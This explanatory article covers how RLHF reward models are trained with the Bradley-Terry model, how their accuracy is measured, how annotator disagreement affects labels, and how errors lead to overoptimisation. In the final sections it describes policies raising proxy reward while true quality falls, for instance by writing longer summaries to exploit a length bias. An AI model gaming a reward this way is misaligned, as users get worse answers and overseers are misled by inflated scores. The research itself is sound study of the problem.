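# Evaluating reward models on open-ended tasks, and how their errors unsettle PPO training

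## How a reward model is trained, scored and used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers. Developers use one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model gives each answer a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human graders, who could not keep up with the volume of answers. If its scores differ from those the graders would have given, training favors the wrong answers, and for many tasks this is hard to detect.

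The difficulty is greatest with open-ended requests. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the panic normal, suggests practising once and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and then recommends rest. Neither reply contains a mistake. Unlike a question about who was president of the United States in 2006, this request has no answer key, and two sensible people may well pick different replies.

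### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Reward model training relies on the fact that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. The prompt, the "chosen" answer and the "rejected" answer together form a preference pair. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The training data for its reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. In many open datasets, a strong language model replaces the human annotators.

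Lambert points out that the label "chosen" means only that an answer was better than the alternative, and both answers may be wrong or both right.

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that already follows instructions. They add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) into a single number, written $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect these numbers to the annotators' choices, nearly everyone uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Sun, Shen and Ton note that it has been used since the 1950s to rate skill and predict wins in board games and sports.

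The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every competitor has a positive strength $p$, and that $A$ beats $B$ with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. A player with twice the strength of the opponent wins two games in three. If each strength is written as $e^{r}$, so that $r$ can be any number, positive or negative, the formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

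Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that $A$ beats $B$ is thus the logistic function of the gap between their scores. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice the algorithm minimises, averaged over all the pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

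Suppose an annotator chose the warm reply, and the reward model scores it 1.3 and the blunt reply 0.5. The gap is 0.8, so the model's probability for the annotator's choice is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$ and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17. The gradient of the loss on a pair is proportional to the probability the model gives the rejected reply, so training corrects the model most strongly on pairs it gets badly wrong, and less as the chosen reply's lead grows.

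The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and neither does adding a different constant for every prompt. A score of 1.3 on one prompt and 0.9 on another therefore does not establish which answer is better. The formula also puts all the answers to a prompt on one scale. If the warm reply beats the blunt one by 0.8, and the blunt one beats a rambling third reply by 0.5, then the warm reply has to beat the rambling one by 1.3, a predicted win rate of 79%. But a majority of real annotators may prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, and no set of scores can reproduce that loop. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry forms a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair.

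### Accuracy and the gold reward

The loss guides training, but people mostly compare finished reward models by accuracy, the share of labelled comparisons in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the proportion of pairs for which the reward model's score gap has the same sign as the true gap. The size of the gap does not affect accuracy, as a few values for the presentation example show.

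| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability given to the chosen answer | Loss | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | right |
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.688 | right |
| −0.01 | 0.4975 | 0.698 | wrong |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | wrong |

Accuracy counts a pair as correct whenever the reward model scores the preferred response higher, so a gap of 0.01 between the two scores, which is close to chance, earns the same credit as a gap of 0.8. If the 0.01 gap falls by 0.02, the pair counts as wrong, though the loss barely changes.

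Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% on pairs, but some benchmarks are harder. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses prompts with one right answer and three wrong ones, where guessing gives 25%. It ignores the size of the gaps between rewards except on prompts with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. There, part of the benchmark score depends on whether the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones, so a reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" scores lower.

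A reward model's accuracy is always measured on a particular set of prompts and answers. During training, the reward model scores on-policy answers, which are sampled from the language model in its current state. Benchmarks instead contain off-policy answers, which other models wrote earlier. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when the two kinds of answers differ substantially.

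The definition also assumes that there is a truth to agree with. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a "ground truth reward function" in the Bradley-Terry formula, as though every answer had a real score and the labels were noisy measurements of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the same algebra but describes the reward model as an approximation of human preferences and the true reward as something nobody observes. This more cautious view is easier to defend for a request like the nervous speaker's. Experimenters still need something to measure against, so they choose a stand-in, usually called the gold reward, and treat it as the truth. It may be fresh human judgements, an answer key where the task has one, or a stronger reward model. An accuracy of 80% therefore means 80% agreement with the chosen stand-in. The reward that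 training actually uses is called the proxy reward.

### Choosing among answers and training on them

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't train the language model. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques to apply extra computation to a query. Best-of-N depends only on which answer scores highest, so doubling every score or shrinking the gaps between them doesn't change the result.

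Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Researchers call the model in training the policy, and they think of it as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over the possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The aim is a policy whose answers score well on average without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

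The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty. It contains the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours answers the old one would almost never have given. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so training code estimates the divergence by comparing the log-probabilities that the two models assign to sampled answers.

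A simple example shows what $\beta$ does. Suppose the policy can give only the warm reply, which scores 1.3, or the blunt one, which scores 0.5, and starts out giving each half the time. Its expected reward is then 0.90. Moving to 90% warm replies raises the expected reward to 1.22, at a KL divergence of 0.37 from the starting policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.04, so the total rises to about 1.18. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 0.37 and the total falls to 0.85, which is worse than not moving at all.

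The best possible policy has a closed form, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* uses to write the reward in terms of the policy. The formula multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the warm reply 69% of the time, which is also the probability that annotators choose it under the Bradley-Terry formula. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the warm reply more than 99.9% of the time. With the same $\beta$ of 0.1 but a reward model whose gap is 0.01, that share is only 52.5%, even though both reward models are equally accurate on this pair.

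The penalty is used because the reward model is a proxy, fitted to a limited sample of answers. A policy optimised against its scores without constraint can reach overoptimisation, where the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

A real policy can produce more answers than anyone could list, so the closed form is impractical and training proceeds by small steps. In a policy-gradient step, the policy samples some answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with a baseline. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers that scored above the baseline more likely and those that scored below it less likely. For example, if the policy writes four replies to the nervous speaker that score 1.3, 0.5, 0.8 and −0.2, the baseline can be their mean, 0.6. The differences from the baseline, called advantages, are then +0.7, −0.1, +0.2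 and −0.8, and they determine how strongly the step raises or lowers each reply's probability.

Without a baseline, the update would make the reply that scored 0.5 more likely just because its score is positive. A baseline that depends only on the prompt makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Using the group's mean score as the baseline also removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in the scores, so adding 5 to all four scores doesn't change the advantages.

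Three algorithms recur in the experiments on reward models. All are versions of this step, and they differ mainly in the baseline and in how they limit each update. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each answer with the mean of the other answers to the same prompt, so the top reply above gets an advantage of 0.93 instead of 0.7. In its basic form, only the learning rate and the KL penalty limit the update. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation, and it stops pushing an answer once its probability has moved past a set range. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the oldest of the three, applies the same kind of limit but gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which learns during the run to predict the reward still to come at each token. This lets PPO identify more precisely which part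 of an answer earned the score, but it adds another large network that must learn well for the run to succeed.

### Three questions in one

A reward model can be good in three different senses, and it can do well in one and badly in another.

*Does it match the labels?* Accuracy on pairs the reward model has not seen measures this, at least for the kinds of prompts and answers in the test. This question takes far fewer resources to check than the other two, which helps explain why benchmarks rely on it.

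The labels may not express the developer's objective. A figure of 69% for the warm reply could mean that every annotator chooses warmth about two times in three, or that 69 annotators in a hundred always choose warmth and the other 31 always choose bluntness. The fitted gap is 0.8 either way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that pooling comparisons from many evaluators "does not recover a neutral 'human preference'", because the score reflects a rule for combining their views, and that rule depends on who was asked, how often, and which loss the developers chose. Even unanimous labels may fail to express the objective. The developer might want the reply that makes tomorrow's presentation go better, but an annotator who has only read the two replies cannot know which one that is.

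*Does training on it produce a better policy?* Only a training run can answer this. Malik and colleagues designed their benchmark partly to predict the results of such runs, but they caution that choosing the highest-scoring reward model does not ensure a good policy. The result also depends on choices made for the run, including the algorithm, the value of $\beta$, the learning rate and the starting policy, so a disappointing policy may come from the reward model or from the training run.

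## Chat answers and research reports on which annotators disagree

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on the labels used to test it. Developers often collect several labels for each preference pair but publish only the majority vote, which hides how often the annotators disagreed. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets of open-ended chat requests, mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the preference was the difference between the two answers' scores.

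Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as split if annotators favoured different answers, unless everyone saw at most a slight difference. Split pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

### Why annotators disagree

To find the causes, the researchers read samples of split pairs and sorted them into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

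| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
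| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer listed things to consider in 356 words, and the second said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a kind of database. One answer described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other showed a command prompt, ready for input. Annotators can disagree about which answer in either pair is better without anyone having made a mistake.

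Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and only a minority from annotator error. The table supports this, though sorting the causes also took judgement. When three of the authors labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the causes was moderate, about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How reward models score the split pairs

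A Bradley-Terry reward model has only the gap between two scores with which to express all this. Suppose a share $p$ of the annotators choose answer $A$, and let $d$ be the gap in its favour. The average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d),$$

and it is smallest when $\sigma(d)=p$, that is, when $d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If six annotators in ten want the short necklace answer and four want the long one, the best gap is $\log 1.5 = 0.405$. As with the warm and blunt replies, the gap would be the same if all ten leaned only slightly towards the short answer, each picking it six times in ten.

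Training treats the two groups identically. If the KL coefficient is 0.1 and the initial policy gives each answer half the time, the optimal policy gives the short answer 98% of the time. The ten people who share a weak preference lose little from this, but in the divided group, four people in ten almost never get the answer they want.

Majority voting makes this worse by turning the 60/40 split into a win for the short answer, so $p$ becomes 1 and no finite gap minimises the loss. Only the other training pairs and limits on training keep the gap from growing.

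Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter language model, some on majority labels and some on every individual vote. They tested each on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. Using every vote made the models less confident overall. On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, the average probability the model assigned to the response it scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But the models still scored split pairs much like agreed ones. A variant trained on aggregated labels to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores gave the two responses scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 0.86 where most annotators saw a tie, and 1.34 on sharply split pairs.

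The researchers also checked whether a small gap predicted disagreement between annotators. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen split pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. A model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.40, which means its gap tended to be larger on split pairs than on agreed ones. Averaging explains part of the problem, because an answer that half the annotators rate 5 and half rate 1 has the same mean as an answer that everyone rates 3.

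### Experts, crowdworkers and model rankings

Disagreement also depends on whom a developer hires. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts who had passed a screening judged each MultiPref pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two pools. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the 10,461 comparisons, so a pool's majority label often depends on a tie-breaking rule. To avoid such rules, the paper's main analysis uses the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other.

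Even there, the pools gave different labels on 23.6% of comparisons. In most of these, one pool called a tie, but on 9.2% of all comparisons the pools named opposite winners. Since people within each pool had agreed, these comparisons were probably easier than average, and Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum. A second dataset, MT-Bench, gave similar results. Across 246 comparisons chosen the same way, its creators and the experts they had recruited gave different labels on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

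Six language models wrote MultiPref's answers, and the two pools ranked those models in the same order. The same happened with the six models in MT-Bench.

A ranking of models can stay the same even when many individual results reverse, because a win rate is an average and reversals in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if switching from experts to crowdworkers reverses 92 of a model's 1,000 results, and 50 of those turn wins into losses while 42 turn losses into wins, its win rate falls by only 0.8 percentage points. In MultiPref, the switch changed the six win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbours in the ranking trade places only if the difference between their changes exceeds the gap between their original win rates.

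The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping, and resampling the comparisons changed the order of at least one pair 28% of the time. The rankings were therefore identical partly by luck and largely because there were few models. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, a new pool would have an 86% chance of changing the rank of at least one, and with twenty models a change would be almost certain. This extrapolation assumes that the shifts are independent and roughly normal, which is hard to test with only six models.

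Errors in the labels of individual comparisons don't cancel out in this way. When a reward model picks the wrong one of N answers to one user's question, an opposite mistake on another user's question doesn't help the first user. Training does average over many pairs, so random reversals partly cancel, but a consistent difference in taste between experts and crowdworkers would not. Jha conjectures that reward models inherit such differences, but tested the idea only on language models used as judges. All three judges agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A reported rate of agreement between a judge and humans is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which group of annotators was used.

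### What noisy labels do to a measured accuracy

Suppose that for every pair there is a majority view in some large population, and that the test uses a single annotator's label, which matches the majority with probability $q$. A reward model matches the majority with probability $a$, its true accuracy. It agrees with the test label if both match the majority or if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

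$$m = aq+(1-a)(1-q) = (1-q)+(2q-1)\,a.$$

| True accuracy $a$ | Measured, $q=0.90$ | Measured, $q=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With $q=0.75$, a reward model that always sides with the majority scores only 0.75. True accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 appear as 0.70 and 0.65, which halves the difference and makes it much harder to detect. If each reward model is tested on its own sample, separating these two by two standard errors requires 100 pairs per model with perfect labels and 700 with the noisy ones.

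We can't observe $q$ directly, but we can roughly estimate it from how often annotators agree. Two independent annotators agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, so $q=0.75$ corresponds to 62.5% agreement, which is typical for open-ended tasks. This level of agreement may also explain why the single-score reward models in *Diverging Preferences*, which have 8 to 70 billion parameters, all had accuracies between 0.64 and 0.68 against individual votes, with the largest doing no better than the smallest.

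If $q$ is known, solving the formula for $a$ gives $a=\frac{m-(1-q)}{2q-1}$. This correction assumes that the reward model's errors are independent of the label errors, and they may well not be. A reward model trained on labels from people who like long answers can learn the same preference and err on the same pairs. For example, a reward model might have a true accuracy of 0.80 and make all its mistakes on pairs where the label is also wrong. With $q=0.75$ again, it agrees with the label on the 75% of pairs where both are right and the 20% where both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is 0.95. A better reward model, with a true accuracy of 0.90 and independent errors, has a measured accuracy of only 0.70. This test ranks the two models in the wrong order, and adding more pairs of the same kind only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

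### Reports and research proposals

Long and specialised answers are harder to label. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains 331 groups of two to four research reports on the same question. AI agents wrote the reports after searching the web, and most are between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. Language models first scored the reports against rubrics, which are weighted lists of points that a good report should cover. Three annotators who held or were studying for a doctorate then ranked each group independently.

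The annotators' initial agreement was 63%. If this means that two annotators chose the same report 63% of the time, $q$ is about 0.75. The annotators then discussed the groups they had ranked differently, which raised agreement to about 85%, and Liu and colleagues discarded the groups that remained unresolved.

On the 160 pairs, the best conventional reward model picked the preferred report 68% of the time, while GPT-4.1, a language model acting as a judge, did so 92% of the time. Correlated errors could explain part of this gap, because other language models produced the initial labels. Liu and colleagues respond that people verified every label and that the two main labelling models were not among those tested. This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because GPT-4.1 had scored a subset of the reports at an early stage. In addition, the model with the best overall average, Gemini 2.5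 Flash, is closely related to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced many of the initial scores.

One pair shows how much the choice of winner can depend on the rubric. The question was about improving small language models through reinforcement learning or through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. The rubric had nine points with a total weight of 18. The winning report covered points worth 10, and the losing one 6. Three language-model judges nevertheless preferred the loser for its newer sources and concrete experimental results.

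Liu and colleagues class this as a failure to follow the rubric, as they do 63.5% of the 52 wrong verdicts they examined by hand. But the winner's lead came from three closely related points about why distillation works better, together worth 6. The loser alone covered one point, experimental evidence for reinforcement learning, which was worth 2. If the rubric's writers had merged the three distillation points into one with a weight of 2, the reports would have tied at 6 each. A reader who cares most about new evidence could defend the judges' choice. The human annotators also worked from the rubrics, so their agreement partly measures how consistently three people applied the same criteria.

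In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked people for an overall judgement without giving them a fixed list of points. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in response to 45 prompts, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored the three proposals for each prompt, met in pairs to discuss their differences, then revised their scores and reported how confident they were.

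The benchmark uses one researcher's revised scores as the gold label for each comparison. It keeps a comparison only if that researcher reported strong confidence and scored the proposals at least two points apart. These criteria, along with a limit on how often any proposal could appear, left 92 comparisons. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues used the two researchers who had rated the same prompt but had not taken part in the discussion. Their scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60% at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

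The label-noise formula gives a $q$ of about 0.87 for agreement of 77%. A model that always matched the majority of researchers would therefore score about 87%, so the human figure is not a ceiling. Fable 5's 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%, but with 92 pairs the measured score has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

### What agreement after discussion measures

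In a post about the benchmark, Baig and colleagues credit its quality to the discussions and the confidence filter. The paper reports that agreement with outside researchers rose from 53% for all judgements before the discussions to 68% for strong-confidence judgements afterwards. The discussions look less effective when separated from the filter, since agreement across all levels of confidence fell slightly, from 53% to 49%. Among strong-confidence judgements it rose from 59% to 68%, but these made up fewer than a fifth of the revised judgements. Discussion may have improved some judgements, and it may also have shown the researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence.

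Two people who have just talked may agree because one noticed a mistake, or because one was more persuasive or more senior. Agreement with people outside the conversation is better evidence that their judgement improved. *TASTE* measures this outside agreement, whereas the 85% in *DeepResearch RewardBench* is agreement among the annotators who had talked.

Transcripts of the *TASTE* discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Conversation can settle these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which only an experiment could settle. A further 21% came from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Two researchers may compromise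 on how to weigh these criteria, but that does not mean either has corrected an error.

Limited time may also have contributed. The researchers had 90 minutes to score the proposals for five prompts, or about six minutes per proposal. In the discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Some kinds of research judgement can be scored by experimental results, without annotators having to agree. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a model an open-ended research problem and lets it design a series of experiments, which a separate coding model carries out. The score depends on how much computation the model needs to match an expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This method works only for problems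 with outcomes that can be measured within the budget, which excludes many of the safety questions in *TASTE* and the choice between a long and a short answer about necklaces.

### Filtering out disagreement

Developers who regard disagreement as noise want to remove it or correct for it. They have a good mathematical argument. Suppose 80% of people would prefer answer $A$ after careful thought, but haste turns a quarter of all votes around at random. The observed share for $A$ is then $0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.25=0.65$. The best Bradley-Terry gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62, but $A$ still comes out ahead. Random errors affecting fewer than half the votes weaken the signal without reversing it, so more labels can make up for them. (Noise that researchers add to the rewards during training raises a separate question.)

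One HelpSteer2 prompt fits this account well. A user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group of integers, and one answer offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. An annotator who knows number theory will reject that answer, but one who doesn't may find it convincing. Their disagreement isn't evidence of what users prefer. A second opinion, a discussion or a better-qualified annotator would improve the label. If none of these is available, a developer would do well to drop the pair.

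For the necklace question, a majority vote would mark the short answer as correct, and a discussion might persuade an annotator to give way, but the users who want a long answer would still want one. Dropping such pairs makes a test more reliable, which is one reason Malik and colleagues mostly avoided subjective labels in *RewardBench 2*. However, the test then measures accuracy only on requests where people agree, and the reward model will still have to score the others during training.

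In Jha's data, the pools disagreed on about half of the comparisons, both when the two models were close in quality and when they were far apart. This is further evidence against treating disagreement as mere noise, because if it came mainly from close calls, the pools should disagree less when one model is much better. The figure covers all comparisons and so depends partly on a tie-breaking rule, and a weaker model can sometimes write the better answer, but close calls alone do not easily explain the pattern.

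### Modelling disagreement

The alternative is to have the reward model predict the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues built variance-aware reward models, which give each answer a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ in place of a single number. The difference between two answers then has mean $\mu_A-\mu_B$ and variance

$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B,$$

where $\rho$ allows for the fact that people tend to rate similar answers alike. In training it is larger for pairs that more annotators called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 stands for a tie, one up to 1.5 in either direction for a slight preference, and anything beyond that for a significant one. Training fits the resulting probabilities to the whole distribution of votes.

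In two example pairs, the mean difference is 0.4 in favour of $A$ and $\rho$ is set to zero. Both answers have a spread of 0.3 in the first pair and 1.5 in the second.

| Predicted vote | Small spread | Large spread |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ significantly better | under 1% | 30% |
| $A$ slightly better | 40% | 18% |
| Tie | 58% | 18% |
| $B$ slightly better | 2% | 15% |
| $B$ significantly better | 0% | 19% |

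An ordinary reward model that learned only the means would give both pairs the same gap. The variance-aware model distinguishes a mild preference that annotators share from a division between them, and a developer could use that distinction to have the policy ask a question or offer both versions.

In practice the predictions are still weak. On MultiPref, the variance-aware model reached an AUROC of 0.615 for spotting sharply split pairs, against 0.458 for a comparable Bradley-Terry model, with practically the same accuracy. A related model that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores did slightly better, at 0.648. Both improve on ordinary reward models, but at an AUROC of 0.615, the model still ranks an agreed pair as more divided than a split one almost four times in ten.

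Even a weak detector can be useful for finding the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues ran the score-distribution model on WildBench, a set of real user requests on which a language model judges the answers, and inspected the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, the answers differed over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Eight prompts were ambiguous. In six of those, one of the tested models asked the user for clarification, and the judge preferred the other answer five times. A model trained to refuse in doubtful cases, or to ask before guessing, would therefore get a lower score. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks.

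A variance-aware model can predict that people will disagree about the necklace answers, but not which answer a particular user wants. For that, a developer needs a personalised reward model, which also takes information about the user as input. If 60 users in 100 want the short answer, always giving it satisfies 60 of them. Choosing at random, with a 60% chance of the short answer, satisfies only 52 on average. A personalised model that predicts each user's taste correctly 80% of the time satisfies 80, but one that is right less than 60% of the time does worse than always giving the short answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on personalised models relied on simulated disagreements, with the features and their frequencies chosen by the researchers, so it is poor evidence of how well such predictions work for real people.

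The number theory question is hard for both kinds of model. If half the annotators fail to notice that the Sieve of Eratosthenes is the wrong method, a variance-aware model learns that the answer is controversial. A personalised one may learn that some users like the flawed answer, and give it to them. Errors contributed to 14% of the MultiPref splits and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, so this would not be rare. Votes alone don't show whether two people want different things or one of them has missed something. Baig and colleagues could tell these cases apart in *TASTE* because they had recorded the researchers explaining their scores to each other.

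## Reward models that lose accuracy as the answers they score change

The reward model has to score on-policy answers, which differ from the off-policy answers that annotators compared. This difference grows as training changes the policy, and even perfect labels would not remove it.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI encountered this loss of accuracy while training language models to summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). They collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, fitted a reward model to them and trained policies on it with PPO. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

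To test how far they could optimise against the reward model, the researchers then trained a series of policies on an earlier version of it, each with a different KL coefficient, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with the human ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains while the labellers' approval fell, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

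A reward model's apparent bias toward longer summaries suggests how it can lose accuracy as the answers it scores change. Labellers made small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. A mild bias toward length does little harm while all the summaries are about equally long, but a policy trained on the scores can increase its reward simply by writing more.

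### A reward model in place of the labellers

Tracing the whole rise and fall with human labels would have been very expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling and by PPO, and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

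The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the measure of distance from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods and from one proxy to another. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward grows at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast that growth slows. This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient, which Gao and colleagues set to zero in most of their PPO runs.

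For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$, which depends only on the number of candidates, $N$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, the gold reward is $d-0.25d^2$, which peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$ and returns to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta=4$.

| Candidates $N$ | KL | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
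| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With these constants, four candidates bring 64% of the possible gain, and going from 147 candidates to 1,000 loses only a twentieth of the possible gain. The last row is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted results up to 60,000, but they did not test it beyond that.

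The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and reaches zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. The best-of-N curve reaches zero at four times the KL of its peak. The two KL scales are not comparable, since PPO needs far more KL for the same gain, partly because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than against KL.

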